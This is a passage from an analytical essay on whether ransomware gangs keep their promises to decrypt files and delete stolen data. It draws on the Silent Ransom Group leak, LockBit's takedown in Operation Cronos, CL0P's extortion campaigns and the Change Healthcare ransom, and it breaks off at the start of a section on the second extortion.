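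The share of files restored matters most to a victim deciding whether to pay, and one who expects to recover two-thirds of her files should offer correspondingly less. Whether the decryptor arrived is a better measure of whether gangs keep their word. The Dutch files contain strong evidence on that but little about how much data came back.

The evidence conflicts most on second demands. Proofpoint's 37% is five times the Dutch rate. For the Dutch files to be consistent with a rate that high, victims of a second demand would have to be about seven times less likely than other payers to have the demand on record. That is possible if second demands tend to arrive months after the police close the file.

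The two sources may also cover different events. Almost two-thirds of the victims in Proofpoint's survey had confirmed a data theft, and the company says second demands draw on stolen data and threats of disclosure as well as locked files. None of the nine further demands in the Dutch files followed a failure to delete stolen data. A gang can return the files as agreed and then charge again over the stolen data. The categories TechRadar lists from the Proofpoint survey allow for this, so some of the 37% may well have had working decryptors.

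Hiscox's 2022 survey found that 36% of payers were "hit again", but a repeat attack isn't always a broken promise. A company that pays one gang and is attacked by a different one two years later also counts as hit again, and the first gang never promised to keep others away.

The share of victims who pay also varies between the surveys, so comparisons between them call for caution. It is 54% in Proofpoint's survey, 72% in Rubrik's and 80% in the later Hiscox survey, compared with a quarter in the Dutch files. Among Proofpoint's American respondents it is 93%. The samples evidently contain very different kinds of victim. Within Proofpoint's survey, the rate of second demands also varies by country. In the United Kingdom it was 22%, according to SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026).

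More recent figures in Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) give a rough ceiling on how often payers recovered nothing. Of 1,214 organisations with encrypted data, 48% paid and got data back, and 2% got nothing back by any means. Even if all of that 2% had paid, only about 4% of payers would have recovered nothing. This is not a ceiling on how often gangs defaulted, because it misses payers whom the gang cheated but who restored their data from backups.

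### Bad faith and bad software

Coveware counts a case as a default if the attackers did not deliver the decryption tool. It treats files damaged during or after encryption as a separate problem, because the damage can limit recovery even when the attackers send everything they promised. TechRadar's *More ransomware victims are paying up, even when data recovery is possible* reports, citing Coveware, that success varied widely between decryption tools and that more companies were finding their operating systems corrupted after restoring their data.

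The three disappearances in the Dutch files are clearly bad faith. Most of the nine further demands probably are too, although some could be honest disputes over a vague deal about which servers the payment covered. The eight late or faulty decryptors are more ambiguous. One service company paid €300,000 after two hours of talks, with no discount, then waited two more days for a working key and was out of action for nine days in all. The attackers already had the money and asked for nothing else, so they had little to gain by stalling. Slow or incompetent support seems a more likely cause of the delay.

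Decryption can fail even when nobody is trying to cheat. In *On the Effectiveness of Ransomware Decryption Tools*, Filiz, Arief and colleagues (2021) tested 78 free tools that security companies had written so that victims could recover files without paying. They filled virtual Windows machines with ordinary documents, pictures and videos, infected them with 61 samples of ransomware, and ran each tool on the strain it was meant to decrypt. Of the 78 tools, 43 (55%) recovered everything, 3 (4%) recovered part, and 32 (41%) recovered nothing.

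Some tools failed to recognise the sample, possibly because criminals had updated the ransomware after the security company wrote its tool. One tool required a password that victims would not have. Another 23 required an unencrypted copy of a locked file, which the tool compared with the locked version to work out the key. A victim without backups may not have one.

Meurs and colleagues cite this study as a reason to expect that decryptors often fail for victims, but it is weak support for that claim because Filiz and colleagues did not test any decryptor supplied by a gang. A security company often has to work out the key, whereas a gang already has it and knows which version of its software it used. The study does show that a high failure rate doesn't prove dishonesty, since the companies behind the failed tools wanted them to work.

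Established gangs have a practical advantage here because writing and testing a decryptor is largely a one-time cost, which a gang with hundreds of victims can spread over all of them. They also learn from earlier payers which files their program damages. Newcomers lack that income and feedback, and some newcomers' software destroys data outright. Meurs and colleagues point to earlier research in which reliable decryption served as a credible sign of professionalism, which gives gangs a reason to spend money on it.

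But gangs have less incentive to provide a key that works well than to deliver one at all. A victim who receives nothing can easily explain what happened, and a negotiator will remember it. A victim who recovers 70% of her files may blame the gang, an old server crash or her own technicians. If later victims hear only that the tool "mostly worked", a gang loses little by skimping on support. This may partly explain why partial recovery is so much more common in the surveys than no recovery, though the difficulty of unlocking thousands of machines in the middle of a crisis would produce the same pattern.

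Sometimes a gang cannot deliver for reasons unrelated to its software or honesty. In January 2020 Coveware was handling a small case in which the attackers, apparently Chinese, used Dharma, ransomware with a fairly reliable record. A week or two into the talks the attackers vanished, and Coveware told its client that they would probably never return. They came back several weeks later and said that a virus had sickened the whole team and left some members too ill to continue, so they could not negotiate or deliver anything. Coveware thought this was a poor excuse. A few months later, during the COVID-19 pandemic, it considered again where the attackers seemed to be based and decided that they had quite possibly been telling the truth.

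## The Silent Ransom Group leak: promises to delete stolen data

The Silent Ransom Group steals files without encrypting them, then charges victims to keep the files secret. It has no decryptor to sell, so its income depends entirely on its promise to delete the stolen data. It has worked this way since 2022, according to *Ransomware in focus* (Steen, 2026), a profile by the response firm S-RM. Security companies also call the gang Luna Moth, Chatty Spider or UNC3753.

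An attack usually starts with a phone call. One gang member poses as IT support, persuades an employee to install remote-access software and keeps the employee calm while a second member copies the files, according to Check Point's study of the gang's documents, which Palmer (2026) reports in *Luna Moth Leaks Shed Light on Ransomware Group's Inner Workings*. The gang also sends people to victims' offices, according to the FBI's May alert, *Silent Ransom Group Impersonating IT Personnel through Social Engineering* (2026). It prefers American law firms, which hold confidential information and lose clients if it gets out. Of the gang's 27 known victims in the first half of 2026, 22 were law firms.

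### What the leak showed

In early October 2026 an unidentified person put thousands of the gang's messages on a Tor site called "The Luna Moth Files" and gave no motive. The messages ran from August 2025 to September 2026. *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending 'agents' into US law firms* (Martin, 2026) describes how the gang tracked victims the way a sales team tracks customers, through stages named "chat", "offer", "contract" and "gold". Members mocked one opening offer of $100,000 as "missing a zero". The figure rose to $3.5 million in later entries for the same negotiation, and the records then list a $6 million contract and the stage "gold".

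About 50 organisations appear in the archive, which was copied from the gang's records, and several had never announced a breach. According to Coveware, the leak identified several victims who had paid to keep their incidents secret.

Parts of the archive are almost certainly genuine. Reuters could not immediately verify the data, but *Leak Exposes Payments to Hacking Group That Has Extorted Law Firms* (Vicens, 2026) reports that Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, found addresses in the archive that it was already tracking. One had received $10 million from a victim in mid-2026.

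The totals are less certain. *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files* (Paganini, 2026) puts the alleged takings at $207 million from 27 law firms in six months, about $7.7 million each. Before the leak, *Dyr nota vid cyberattacker mot internationella advokatbyråer* (Karpmyr, 2026), a Swedish legal news story, reported that international law firms had paid at least $50 million that year to all attackers combined. Both could be right, since firms that pay for silence tend not to report the payment. But the larger figure comes from the gang's own records, and the same archive contains a lot of boasting, so the figure may be exaggerated.

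One law firm told the gang that its executives had authorised $1 million, but that it wanted proof that every digital and physical copy would be destroyed. It cited evidence that another gang, LockBit, had kept the data of victims who paid. The firm had reason to ask about physical copies, because it knew that somebody had walked into its New York office and copied files onto a flash drive.

The gang could hardly have made an honest promise about that drive. It used Telegram advertisements disguised as courier, security or nightclub jobs to recruit the people it sent into offices. Its apparent leader estimated that one recruit in ten was usable. Some vanished with the money, and members discussed tracking the others in case they stole from the gang or went to the FBI. Even if the gang had wiped its own servers, a recruit it did not trust could still have kept a copy.

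### Why silence is harder to sell than a key

The victim cannot check that the data was deleted, and the gang can easily keep a secret copy. If the data does surface, the victim may not be able to tell who broke the promise. The affiliate, the brand's owners, a recruit with a flash drive and an earlier intruder on the same network may all have held copies, and each can blame the others. Other misuse stays hidden from the victim. Check Point Research found in the leaked chats of The Gentlemen that the gang had used data stolen from one victim to attack a second company. It is unclear whether the first victim had paid, but a victim who had paid would have had little chance of noticing.

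The detection probability d in the reputation model is therefore much lower for silence than for a decryptor.

### When the data has another buyer

Li and Liao (2021), in *Game Theory of Data-selling Ransomware*, work out what happens when a gang can sell stolen data as well as collect a ransom. In their model the gang demands a ransom R and the victim pays or refuses. The gang then decides whether to return the files, which costs it C_r, and finally whether to sell the data. A sale brings in the market price D less the cost of finding a buyer and handling the deal, C_d. The gang's profit from selling, A, is therefore D − C_d if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its total profit from one victim is

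π = pR + sA − rC_r

where p is 1 if the victim pays, s is 1 if the gang sells the data, r is 1 if it returns the files, and each is otherwise 0.

Suppose the gang deals with this victim only once and has no reputation to consider. As in the older models, it would keep the files locked even if paid, so the victim refuses to pay. The gang earns nothing in those models, but here it sells the data whenever A is positive and earns A. Li and Liao point out that good backups and a firm policy of never paying would ruin a gang that only encrypts, but don't remove the profit from data theft.

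Li and Liao then allow for reputation. A gang that can only threaten to publish data earns the most with a perfect record of leaking when victims refuse to pay and not leaking when they pay. But a gang that can sell the data may earn more by cheating strategically.

The condition derived earlier for returning files helps to explain this. A trusted gang that sells data earns r from each victim who pays and A from the data of each one who refuses. A gang that nobody trusts sells everyone's data and earns A from each. Trust is therefore worth q(r)(r − A) per attack, where q(r) is the share of victims who pay. One secret sale of a payer's data gains the gang A and destroys that trust with probability d, so silence pays only if

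δ ≥ A / (d · q(r)(r − A) + A).

This is the earlier condition with A in place of c, so the same table of thresholds applies. Suppose the most any victim would pay for silence is $10 million, and a payer's data would sell for a profit of $1 million. If one secret sale in a hundred is discovered, the gang needs a discount factor of at least 0.98 to keep its promise. If the profit is only $100,000, the threshold is still 0.80.

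The temptation also grows as more victims pay. Once a gang has sent out its decryptors, it has nothing left to withhold, but a gang that kept every payer's files can sell them all at once. Even if discovery were certain, the gang in the $1 million example would need a δ of 0.33 to resist selling one payer's data and 0.93 to resist selling the data of 27. A gang could therefore be reliable in its first months and become unreliable as the files piled up, even if it remained just as patient. Deleting the data would remove the temptation, but victims can't see the deletion, so it earns the gang no extra trust.

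All this assumes that somebody wants to buy the data. *Ransomware Groups* (Schwartz, 2024) reports that the threat-intelligence firm KELA found no evidence that Akira had ever sold a victim's data, although the gang regularly threatened to. If a sale costs more than it brings in, A is zero and the older model applies. For many stolen files, the buyer who would pay the most is probably the company they came from, which makes re-extortion more tempting than resale. Re-extortion is also easier to detect, since the victim receives the demand.

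### The record

In late 2020, when data theft was still fairly new to ransomware, Coveware published a list of defaults by gangs, which Dissent (2020) reproduces in *Don't pay ransom on the promise your data will be deleted*. Sodinokibi threatened victims again weeks after they had paid, using the same data. Netwalker and Mespinoza posted data belonging to companies that had paid to prevent it. Conti showed its victims fake files as proof of deletion. The remaining entry, for the related gangs Maze, Sekhmet and Egregor, is a weaker example, because they posted data before victims knew any was missing, and so before anyone had paid for a promise.

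These were prominent brands with a lot of future income to lose, but the list has no counts, so it does not show how often they cheated. Dissent, the pseudonymous blogger who runs DataBreaches.Net, thought it was a shame that Coveware and other experts had not publicly named the defaulters right away. Criminals had been assuring victims that nobody would pay a gang caught lying, and victims still believed it. The probability of detection was therefore low partly because professionals who knew about defaults said little.

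PowerSchool, an American company whose software holds school records, paid after hackers stole its data in December 2024, and it received a video that supposedly showed them deleting it. In May 2025 school authorities in Canada and North Carolina received extortion demands, with samples that PowerSchool matched to the December theft. The demands went to PowerSchool's customers, who had struck no deal with anyone. (Change Healthcare, which processes American medical claims, had faced a second demand in 2024 over data its owner had already paid to protect.)

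KELA tested whether Akira and Black Basta keep a smaller promise, which is to delete the negotiation chat once a victim pays so that other people can't find evidence of the attack. Akira did not delete its chats, and Black Basta appeared not to have done so in at least a third of the known incidents. This is one of the few parts of the secrecy promise that outsiders can check, because they can see whether a chat still exists. Deleting a chat takes almost no effort, so the failure looks more like indifference than greed, but old chats can still do a lot of damage, as the Silent Ransom Group's victims found out.

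Akira also sells its services separately. The decryptor makes up 50% to 70% of the demand, "evidence of data removal" 25% to 50%, and a security report less than 10%. A victim who pays for the second item receives only evidence and has to trust that Akira deleted the data.

A payment to a gang called Kairos became public much as the law firms' payments did. Popa (2026), in *US government body paid $1M in data-theft extortion*, describes a case study that Rakesh Krishnan wrote for Ransom-ISAC, a group that shares information about ransomware. Krishnan concluded from a leaked negotiation chat and a trail of Bitcoin transfers that an American government body had paid about $1 million to keep stolen files private. He found no encryption software and no demand for a decryption key.

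File names in the gang's samples suggest that the victim was Union County, Ohio, although neither side has confirmed it. The county reported an attack in May 2025 and notified 45,487 people that outsiders had taken data including Social Security numbers and fingerprints. It described the attack as ransomware, which doesn't quite fit a gang that apparently encrypts nothing. If the county was the victim, it paid $1 million and still had to notify those people.

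### What payers may have received

Broken promises are more likely to come to light than kept ones, so a list of bad cases is weak evidence about the typical deal. In July 2026, three months before the leak, Steen wrote that S-RM knew of no instance in which the Silent Ransom Group had failed to honour a settlement. Payers got a copy of the stolen data, proof of its deletion, a report on how the attackers had got in, and a promise not to publish the data or attack again. The gang generally published the data of victims who refused to pay, sometimes after revealing their names on its site one letter at a time, but victims who paid apparently avoided this.

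S-RM could have noticed publication, a second demand or a second attack, but probably not a private sale. Steen does not give the number of settlements, and a clean record over a small number proves little. If there were ten, a gang that detectably cheated one payer in four would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of a clean record. S-RM also has some reason to view the outcomes favorably, because it handled some of these negotiations for its clients.

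Some payers may not need permanent secrecy. A law firm holding the papers for an unannounced merger needs them kept secret until the announcement, after which much of the information loses its value. A gang that wants to keep extorting law firms has reason to stay quiet that long, even if nobody should trust it to do so for ten years. Other firms may want time to tell their clients before the data appears on a leak site.

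Krebs on Security (2026) describes a gang calling itself Scattered Lapsus ShinyHunters, which threatens executives and their families and makes false emergency calls that send armed police to their homes. Some victims reportedly pay to end the harassment as much as to contain the data. Payers can observe an end to harassment, unlike deletion of the data. An expert on the gang still advises victims to refuse and say nothing more, because engaging brings more harassment and the gang is too quarrelsome to rely on.

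A company may also pay so that it can show clients, insurers or a court that it tried everything. A deletion log is useful for that even if it is worthless as proof of deletion. Coveware doubts that the tactic works and says paying doesn't meaningfully reduce the likelihood of litigation.

The October leak was not clearly a broken promise by the Silent Ransom Group. The gang had promised not to publish its victims' data, and someone else published its chats. The promises Steen lists don't include destroying the gang's own records. The leak would look more like a broken promise if the leaker was a member, but nobody has established who it was.

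The distinction matters less to the next victim, who wants to know whether the secret will be kept. A gang may keep every promise and still store a year of names and prices where a thief or a disgruntled colleague can reach them. It then fails the fifth condition of the reputation model, the ability to do what it promised, and a victim has no more reason to pay than if it had cheated.

### How buyers responded

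The gang CL0P has run the same operation five times, so we can compare buyers over several years. It obtains a flaw unknown to the maker of some widely used business software, copies data from as many of the software's customers as it can before anyone notices, and then extorts them one by one without encrypting anything. The estimates below come from Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026).

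| Software attacked | Organisations affected | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Accellion, early 2021 | more than 100 | about 25% |
| GoAnywhere, March 2023 | 100 to 150 | about 20% |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 | about 2.5% |
| Cleo, 2024 | several hundred | none that Coveware recorded |
| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | – | no figure, but among the lowest |

Coveware concludes that the business weakened with every campaign. The share of victims who paid did fall each time, but Coveware's figures imply that 50 to 75 victims paid after MOVEit, compared with perhaps 25 after Accellion. CL0P may therefore have had its best year after most victims had stopped paying. These estimates are rough because the percentages come from the cases Coveware handled.

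Factors other than trust can explain the early declines. Many MOVEit victims could work out what CL0P had taken, and the Cleo data was not very sensitive. The Oracle campaign is a better test, because most victims could not tell what was missing and the systems held valuable commercial records. Under those conditions, many victims would have paid in 2021, but very few did in 2025.

Victims' behavior had evidently changed, but distrust is only one possible reason. In the reputation model, a victim pays when the ransom is below βv, where β is the chance that the gang delivers and v is what delivery is worth to the victim. Repeated stories of retained data and second demands lower β. But a victim who pays must still notify regulators and customers and may still face lawsuits, which lowers v even if the gang is honest. Coveware gives both reasons and cannot separate their effects. To the extent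 that distrust is responsible, CL0P is probably losing ransoms because other gangs broke their promises, as one would expect if victims cannot tell one gang's deletion promise from another's.

Coveware's figures for all its cases show a similar pattern. The share of clients who paid over stolen data alone rose slightly in the third quarter of 2026, from 15% in the second, but Coveware considers the rise ordinary variation near a historic low. Nearly 80% of incidents ended without a payment. The median payment rose by 167% from about $150,000 in the second quarter, while the average fell by 45% from about $1.9 million. Because these changes are so large, the figures are probably based on a small number of payments.

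Coveware's figures also describe only its own clients. Coveware sells response services and belongs to Veeam, a backup company that benefits when victims restore their systems instead of paying. Its October report opens with a letter to law firm partners that Coveware calls fear, uncertainty and doubt. Coveware advises clients against paying for silence, so they probably pay less often than other victims. The bias could also run the other way, because a company that would never consider paying has less need of a negotiator and may never appear in the figures.

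The leak suggests that the first bias is large. The Silent Ransom Group's alleged average of $7.7 million per law firm is more than seven times Coveware's third-quarter average. Even if the gang exaggerated by half, many of the year's largest payments for silence must have been handled by someone other than Coveware. The companies that have stopped paying seem to be mostly those that would be embarrassed by exposure but would survive it. Law firms, whose business depends on confidentiality, were still paying millions for a promise that at least one of them openly doubted.

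Coveware expects some gangs to respond by going back to encrypting files, because victims pay more predictably for a working key. It made a similar forecast in February, before the leak. If Coveware is right, victims' distrust of promises to delete data will push some gangs back towards promising a working key, which victims can check.

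## LockBit: the brand, the leak site and the police attack on its reputation

LockBit was behind at least a quarter of the world's ransomware attacks in 2023, according to the security company Trend Micro. The gang began in September 2019 as "ABCD" and was advertising on Russian crime forums as LockBit by January 2020. Over the next four years it attacked more than 2,500 organisations and extorted more than $500 million, according to SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026). In February 2024 police from ten countries seized its servers and also tried to ruin its reputation.

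LockBit's administrator, who called himself LockBitSupp, gave press interviews and paid people $1,000 to get a tattoo of the gang's logo. Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich who has written a book on ransomware gangs, explains why gangs seek publicity in *LABScon24 Replay*, a recorded conference talk. A gang lives by theft and deception, yet it has to convince each new victim that it will keep a bargain. So it needs its earlier attacks to be widely known, and relies on journalists and security companies to publicize them. Smeets wants both groups to adopt a code of ethics for reporting on gangs.

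### What LockBit could show a victim

Smeets told Computer Weekly that LockBit's affiliates usually offered to decrypt two files free. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas* (Gray, Manatova and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how this worked from a leaked database of the gang's control panel. Affiliates could not decrypt anything, so when a victim asked for a test in the chat, the affiliate passed a few locked files to the administrator. The unlocked copies usually came back several hours later, or the next day if the administrator was offline.

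A successful test decryption proves that the affiliate can reach whoever holds the right key, but not that the victim will get it. Success with a few sample files is also a poor guide to whether the decryptor will restore a large database. Nor does the test prove that the attacker belongs to LockBit. In September 2022 somebody leaked the program that builds the gang's ransomware, and outsiders began using it. Since the builder produces a decryptor along with each encryptor, an impostor could probably pass the same test.

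The support chat was meant to show that victims would get help. Ferhat Dikbiyik of Black Kite, quoted in ITPro's *LockBit ransomware group falls victim to hackers itself*, described replies suited to the victim's time zone and guidance on recovering virtual servers, and called it "structured customer service". Prompt, competent answers before payment show that the attackers know their software, but the gang has less reason to help once it has been paid. Britain's National Crime Agency, which led the police operation, said in *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* (2024) that it had found numerous cases in which the decryptor failed after payment and neither the affiliate nor LockBit offered any support. The agency gave no total, so we can't compare LockBit's failure rate with the one in the Dutch police files.

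LockBit also published rules for its affiliates, who collected ransoms themselves. The administrator released a decryptor only after the affiliate had passed on the gang's 20%. Gray and colleagues checked this rule against Bitcoin records and found that commissions of about 20% arrived within 24 hours of the ransom. US prosecutors' figures are consistent with that rate. They allege that the administrator received over $100 million of the $500 million, according to SecurityWeek. The rule was credible because the administrator could withhold the decryptor from affiliates who didn't pay.

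The rules on conduct had no similar backing. In December 2022 an affiliate attacked a children's hospital in Toronto. LockBitSupp apologised on the leak site, said the hospital had received a free decryptor, and said he had blocked the attacker for breaking the rules. The gang's seized records showed that the affiliate remained active until February 2024, built 127 more attacks, took part in 50 more negotiations and received several ransoms. The hospital could tell whether it had a decryptor, but nobody outside the gang could check the ban. Enforcing it would have cost LockBit its share of that affiliate's later ransoms.

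The leak site is the strongest of these devices, because anyone can see from the stolen files on it that the gang carries out its threat. A victim that pays can also check that the gang has removed its name. Outsiders learn less from a missing name, because the victim may have paid or the gang may never have listed it.

LockBit carried out its threat less consistently than its site suggested. In the 2025 database, 81 victims negotiated. Of these, 18 paid and 63 did not. Only 11 of the organisations LockBit named on its site during the same months had negotiated, so at least 52 of the 63 were not named. Some of those were probably still negotiating when the records end, but a victim who refused to pay had a fair chance of not being named, at least for some months.

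Staying off the leak site doesn't keep a victim out of the news either. The National Crime Agency gave Smeets supervised access to the seized records, and he compared press coverage of 100 victims who paid with coverage of 100 who refused. The press was more likely to write about those who paid. In a keynote quoted by Black Hat (2025), he said that paying doesn't appear to reduce public exposure and may increase it.

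This doesn't prove that paying attracts reporters, because a company whose operations have stopped completely is probably more likely both to pay and to make the news. Smeets considers the result preliminary and hopes to test it further. A writer for the security site WeLiveSecurity, who heard the keynote, argued that paying can still be cheaper, because recovery without a key may cost several times as much. That may be right, but the argument applies to paying for a decryptor, not to paying to keep an attack quiet.

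### One name, many hands

The seized records listed 194 affiliates, of whom 148 had built attacks and 119 had negotiated with victims. Of the negotiators, 39 appear never to have received a ransom. That leaves 80 who did, the number Smeets also gives. A victim who looked up LockBit's record therefore saw the combined conduct of at least 80 paid affiliates and could not tell which of them had attacked her.

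An affiliate who cheats bears only part of the loss of trust, and he can leave the bad record behind by moving to another gang. The gang recorded differences between affiliates that victims could not see. The security company Forescout found in the 2025 database that the administrators had labelled some affiliates "newbie" and only five "verified".

LockBit's control over the decryptor did not solve this problem, because it protected the gang's 20% share better than it protected paying victims. An affiliate who kept the entire ransom would get no key to pass on to the victim who had paid him.

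The National Crime Agency established that LockBit did not routinely delete the data of victims who paid. According to *Did LockBit really delete your data if you paid them* (2024), a DataBreaches.net post, even the affiliates didn't know this, so an affiliate could promise deletion in good faith and still mislead the victim. Smeets found that affiliates were too busy with new victims to search stolen files for compromising material, so the gang may have kept the data more from neglect than from any plan to sell it.

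### Operation Cronos

On 20 February 2024 the police took over LockBit's leak site, its source code and the panel affiliates used to run their attacks. They had already copied the gang's records. SC Media's *LockBit gang hobbled by international takedown* reports that affiliates who tried to log in saw a message that the police had the gang's chats, victim details and the sums extorted.

The police rebuilt the leak site in its original style, complete with LockBit's countdown clocks, and posted new material there every day for a week before shutting it down. According to the security company WatchGuard, the posts included pictures of the administrators' panel, the page where affiliates negotiated and what appeared to be a list of victims. The police also offered victims free help with decryption, using about 1,000 keys taken from the gang.

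Police brought LockBit's leak site back online twice. On 7 May they identified LockBitSupp as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian who had offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him, and Britain, the United States and Australia imposed sanctions on him. On 1 October they told the gang's remaining partners that "LockBit let you down" and announced more arrests, including that of an alleged LockBit developer.

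Police attacked LockBit's name because ransomware gangs often rebuild within a few months of losing their servers. Axios' *Dealing a lasting blow to a ransomware ring* (2025) quotes Brett Leatherman of the FBI, who said the aim was to make LockBit "radioactive". A gang can replace its servers cheaply, but it needs years to build a good record. Once that record is ruined, it has to trade under a bad name or start again under an unknown one.

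Criminals in other markets face the same choice. *What To Do Against Ransomware* (Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, 2024) cites research on 220 sellers who moved to a new site after police closed their darknet market. Most started over under a new identity and lost the reputation they had earned.

LockBit also had two sets of customers. Victims paid for a decryption key and for silence, while affiliates gave up a fifth of each ransom for software, support and anonymity. Police used the captured site to show victims that LockBit had not deleted stolen data after they paid, and to show affiliates that it had not kept them hidden. LockBitSupp could not easily dismiss this as rumour, because the material came from the gang's own systems and appeared on its own site.

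However, the police want victims to stop paying, and they chose what to publish. A gang that "did not routinely delete" stolen data may have deleted some of it. Smeets, who is not a police officer and saw the records himself, supports the main finding, saying that LockBit often failed to delete data as promised.

### LockBit since the takedown

LockBit had a new leak site running by the end of February 2024 and padded it with old victims. Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs* counted 154 victims claimed on the site by 16 May, against 268 in the same period of 2023. At least 48 of the 154 had been listed before, so the number of new victims claimed fell by at least 60%. The National Crime Agency reported in May that monthly attacks in Britain had dropped by 73% since the takedown and that only 69 affiliates were still active.

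In December 2024 the gang launched LockBit 4.0 and offered affiliates entry for $777, apparently without vetting them. On 7 May 2025, a year to the day after the police named Khoroshev, intruders defaced the new panel with a message that began "Don't do crime" and released its database, the one Gray and colleagues studied. It covered a little over four months. In that time 18 victims paid about $2.46 million, and one payment of $2.1 million made up most of it. The other 17 averaged about $21,000. (Smeets counts only eight payments in the same period, but Gray and colleagues matched all 18 to Bitcoin transactions.)

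That is about $570,000 a month, compared with about $10 million a month before the takedown, when victims paid $500 million over roughly four years. LockBitSupp played down the breach, saying it affected only a minor "lite" panel. If he was telling the truth, the gang had other income that the database doesn't show. Even so, Gray and colleagues found that payments to a much wider set of LockBit's Bitcoin addresses fell steeply after the takedown.

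LockBit is still operating in 2026, using version 5.0 of its software. RansomLook's public tracker page *Lockbit5* had recorded 336 posts on that version's leak site by 22 August. According to IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026), the site listed 26 and 33 victims in two consecutive weeks of June, then between four and ten a week from early August. Intel 471's count for early 2023 averages about 23 a week, so the gang briefly passed its 2023 pace and then fell well below it.

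These listings are the gang's own claims, and they are a poor measure of trust. A leak site mainly names victims who have not paid, so if fewer victims pay, a gang will have more names to post from the same number of attacks.

### Separating reputation from arrests and sanctions

Smeets told Computer Weekly that LockBit is "so tarnished" that it would remain a shadow of itself even with new infrastructure. Gray and colleagues also see lasting damage to its reputation. Their main evidence is a drop in what they report as the share of attacks that led to payment, from 54% for LockBit 3.0, the version in use before the takedown, to 11.5% for LockBit 4.0. But the 54% is the share of affiliates who built attacks and received at least one ransom, not a share of attacks. The National Crime Agency counted at least 2,110 victims who negotiated with the gang before the takedown, but didn't say in its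 statement how many paid.

Affiliates can be compared with affiliates, as in the table below.

| Affiliates who | LockBit 3.0, to February 2024 | LockBit 4.0, December 2024 to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| registered | 194 | 75 |
| built an attack | 148 | 54 |
| negotiated with a victim | 119 | 35 |
| received a ransom | 80 | 10 |

Of the affiliates who built an attack, 54% received a ransom under the old version and 19% under the new one, but the older group had about 20 months to earn one and the newer group had just over four. If the older affiliates had received their first ransoms at a steady rate, I roughly estimate that only about 12% would have been paid in the first four months or so. If most of them were instead paid soon after joining, affiliates' chances of being paid did fall. The table doesn't show which happened, but the number of affiliates and the amount of money clearly fell.

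The sanctions on Khoroshev cannot explain the early fall in attacks, because the National Crime Agency reported the fall on the day they were announced. The same statement disclosed the failed decryptors and the sham ban, so those revelations probably came too late to explain it either. The remaining explanations are the loss of the panel, the arrest of two affiliates and the message telling the other affiliates that the police had their records. Any of these could drive affiliates away even if victims' views of LockBit stayed the same.

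The arrest of one LockBit affiliate in June 2023 had not stopped the gang. In the 17 cases where Meurs and colleagues could see how a gang reacted to official action, eight continued, seven stopped and two took a new name. Those that stopped had most often lost their leak-site servers. Nine of the 13 police officers, prosecutors and security experts the researchers interviewed still thought such takedowns were only symbolic. The sample is small and ends two weeks after the LockBit seizure.

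By the time LockBit 4.0 appeared, sanctions gave victims a reason to refuse payment even if they trusted LockBit completely, because the money might reach Khoroshev and break the law. Arete, a company that responds to ransomware attacks, expects this to be a substantial barrier to the gang's recovery. The gang also had weaker affiliates. The National Crime Agency judged that less sophisticated attackers carried out the attacks that followed the takedown, and Gray and colleagues suggest that the low entry fee brought in beginners after well-known affiliates left. Two hacker forums, Exploit and XSS, had banned LockBitSupp, which made recruiting harder. Analyst1's *Ransomware Diaries* described serious operational problems that LockBit was already hiding in August 2023, before the police operation.

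There is some direct evidence that victims heard what the police had found. The law firm that cited LockBit's record was negotiating with a different gang, the Silent Ransom Group, and was still prepared to pay. More than a year after the police first exposed LockBit, a victim paid the gang $2.1 million, so at least one victim thought a deal was worth the risk.

The best test would compare the share of LockBit's victims who paid before and after the disclosures, counting only victims whom sanctions did not affect. Nobody appears to have published those figures. The available evidence suggests that the whole operation badly weakened LockBit for about two years, but it doesn't show how much of that came from lost trust.

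Khoroshev has also kept the LockBit name. If victims' distrust were the gang's main problem, he could have relaunched under a new one, as other gangs have done. He may think the old name still attracts affiliates, who care more about income and software than about whether victims' data gets deleted. Or he may see no point in changing it, because the sanctions and criminal charges are against him personally and would still apply under a new name.

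## Change Healthcare: a gang that cheated its own partner

Two weeks after police seized LockBit's servers, a rival gang called BlackCat, also known as ALPHV, shut itself down. It had just collected $22 million from the owner of Change Healthcare, an American company that processes billions of medical transactions a year. The gang apparently kept the whole sum, including the share it owed to the affiliate who said he had carried out the attack, and the affiliate still had the stolen data.

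### The attack, the ransom and the complaint

Andrew Witty, chief executive of Change Healthcare's owner, UnitedHealth Group, gave a US Senate committee the company's account of the attack in *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024). On 12 February 2024 criminals used compromised login details to enter a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity. They copied data, and on 21 February they encrypted Change's systems. UnitedHealth disconnected Change's data centres to stop the attack from spreading. Pharmacists had to submit claims by hand, and at least one rural medical practice struggled to pay its staff.

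Witty told the committee that he made the decision to pay. He also confirmed that the ransom was $22 million, according to The Record's *UnitedHealth CEO confirms company paid $22 million ransom in heated Senate hearing*.

Krebs on Security (2024) reports that on 1 March a cryptocurrency address that researchers had already linked to BlackCat received about that amount in a single transfer. Two days later a user called Notchy complained on RAMP, a Russian-language ransomware forum. He said that he was the affiliate behind the attack, and that Change had paid for a decryption key and to keep four terabytes of data off the internet. He said BlackCat had then suspended his account and put him off with excuses.

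On 5 March a BlackCat representative replied that the gang had been trying to fix a problem with the transactions but had decided to close, and blamed "the feds". Its website displayed an FBI seizure notice, which several researchers noticed somebody had copied from the FBI's actual seizure of the site in December 2023. Computer Weekly, citing Reuters, reported that Britain's National Crime Agency said there had been no police action. According to the security company Socket, the gang offered its source code for $5 million, and even RAMP's administrator called the closure an exit scam, meaning that the gang had shut down suddenly to keep money it owed.

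Socket reports that a former BlackCat administrator told DataBreaches.net that Change did receive a decryptor. The claim comes from one anonymous criminal, and Witty did not mention a key when he described rebuilding Change's systems from the ground up. If it is true, BlackCat kept its promise to Change, which cost it almost nothing, even though it cheated its partner out of millions.

### The second extortion

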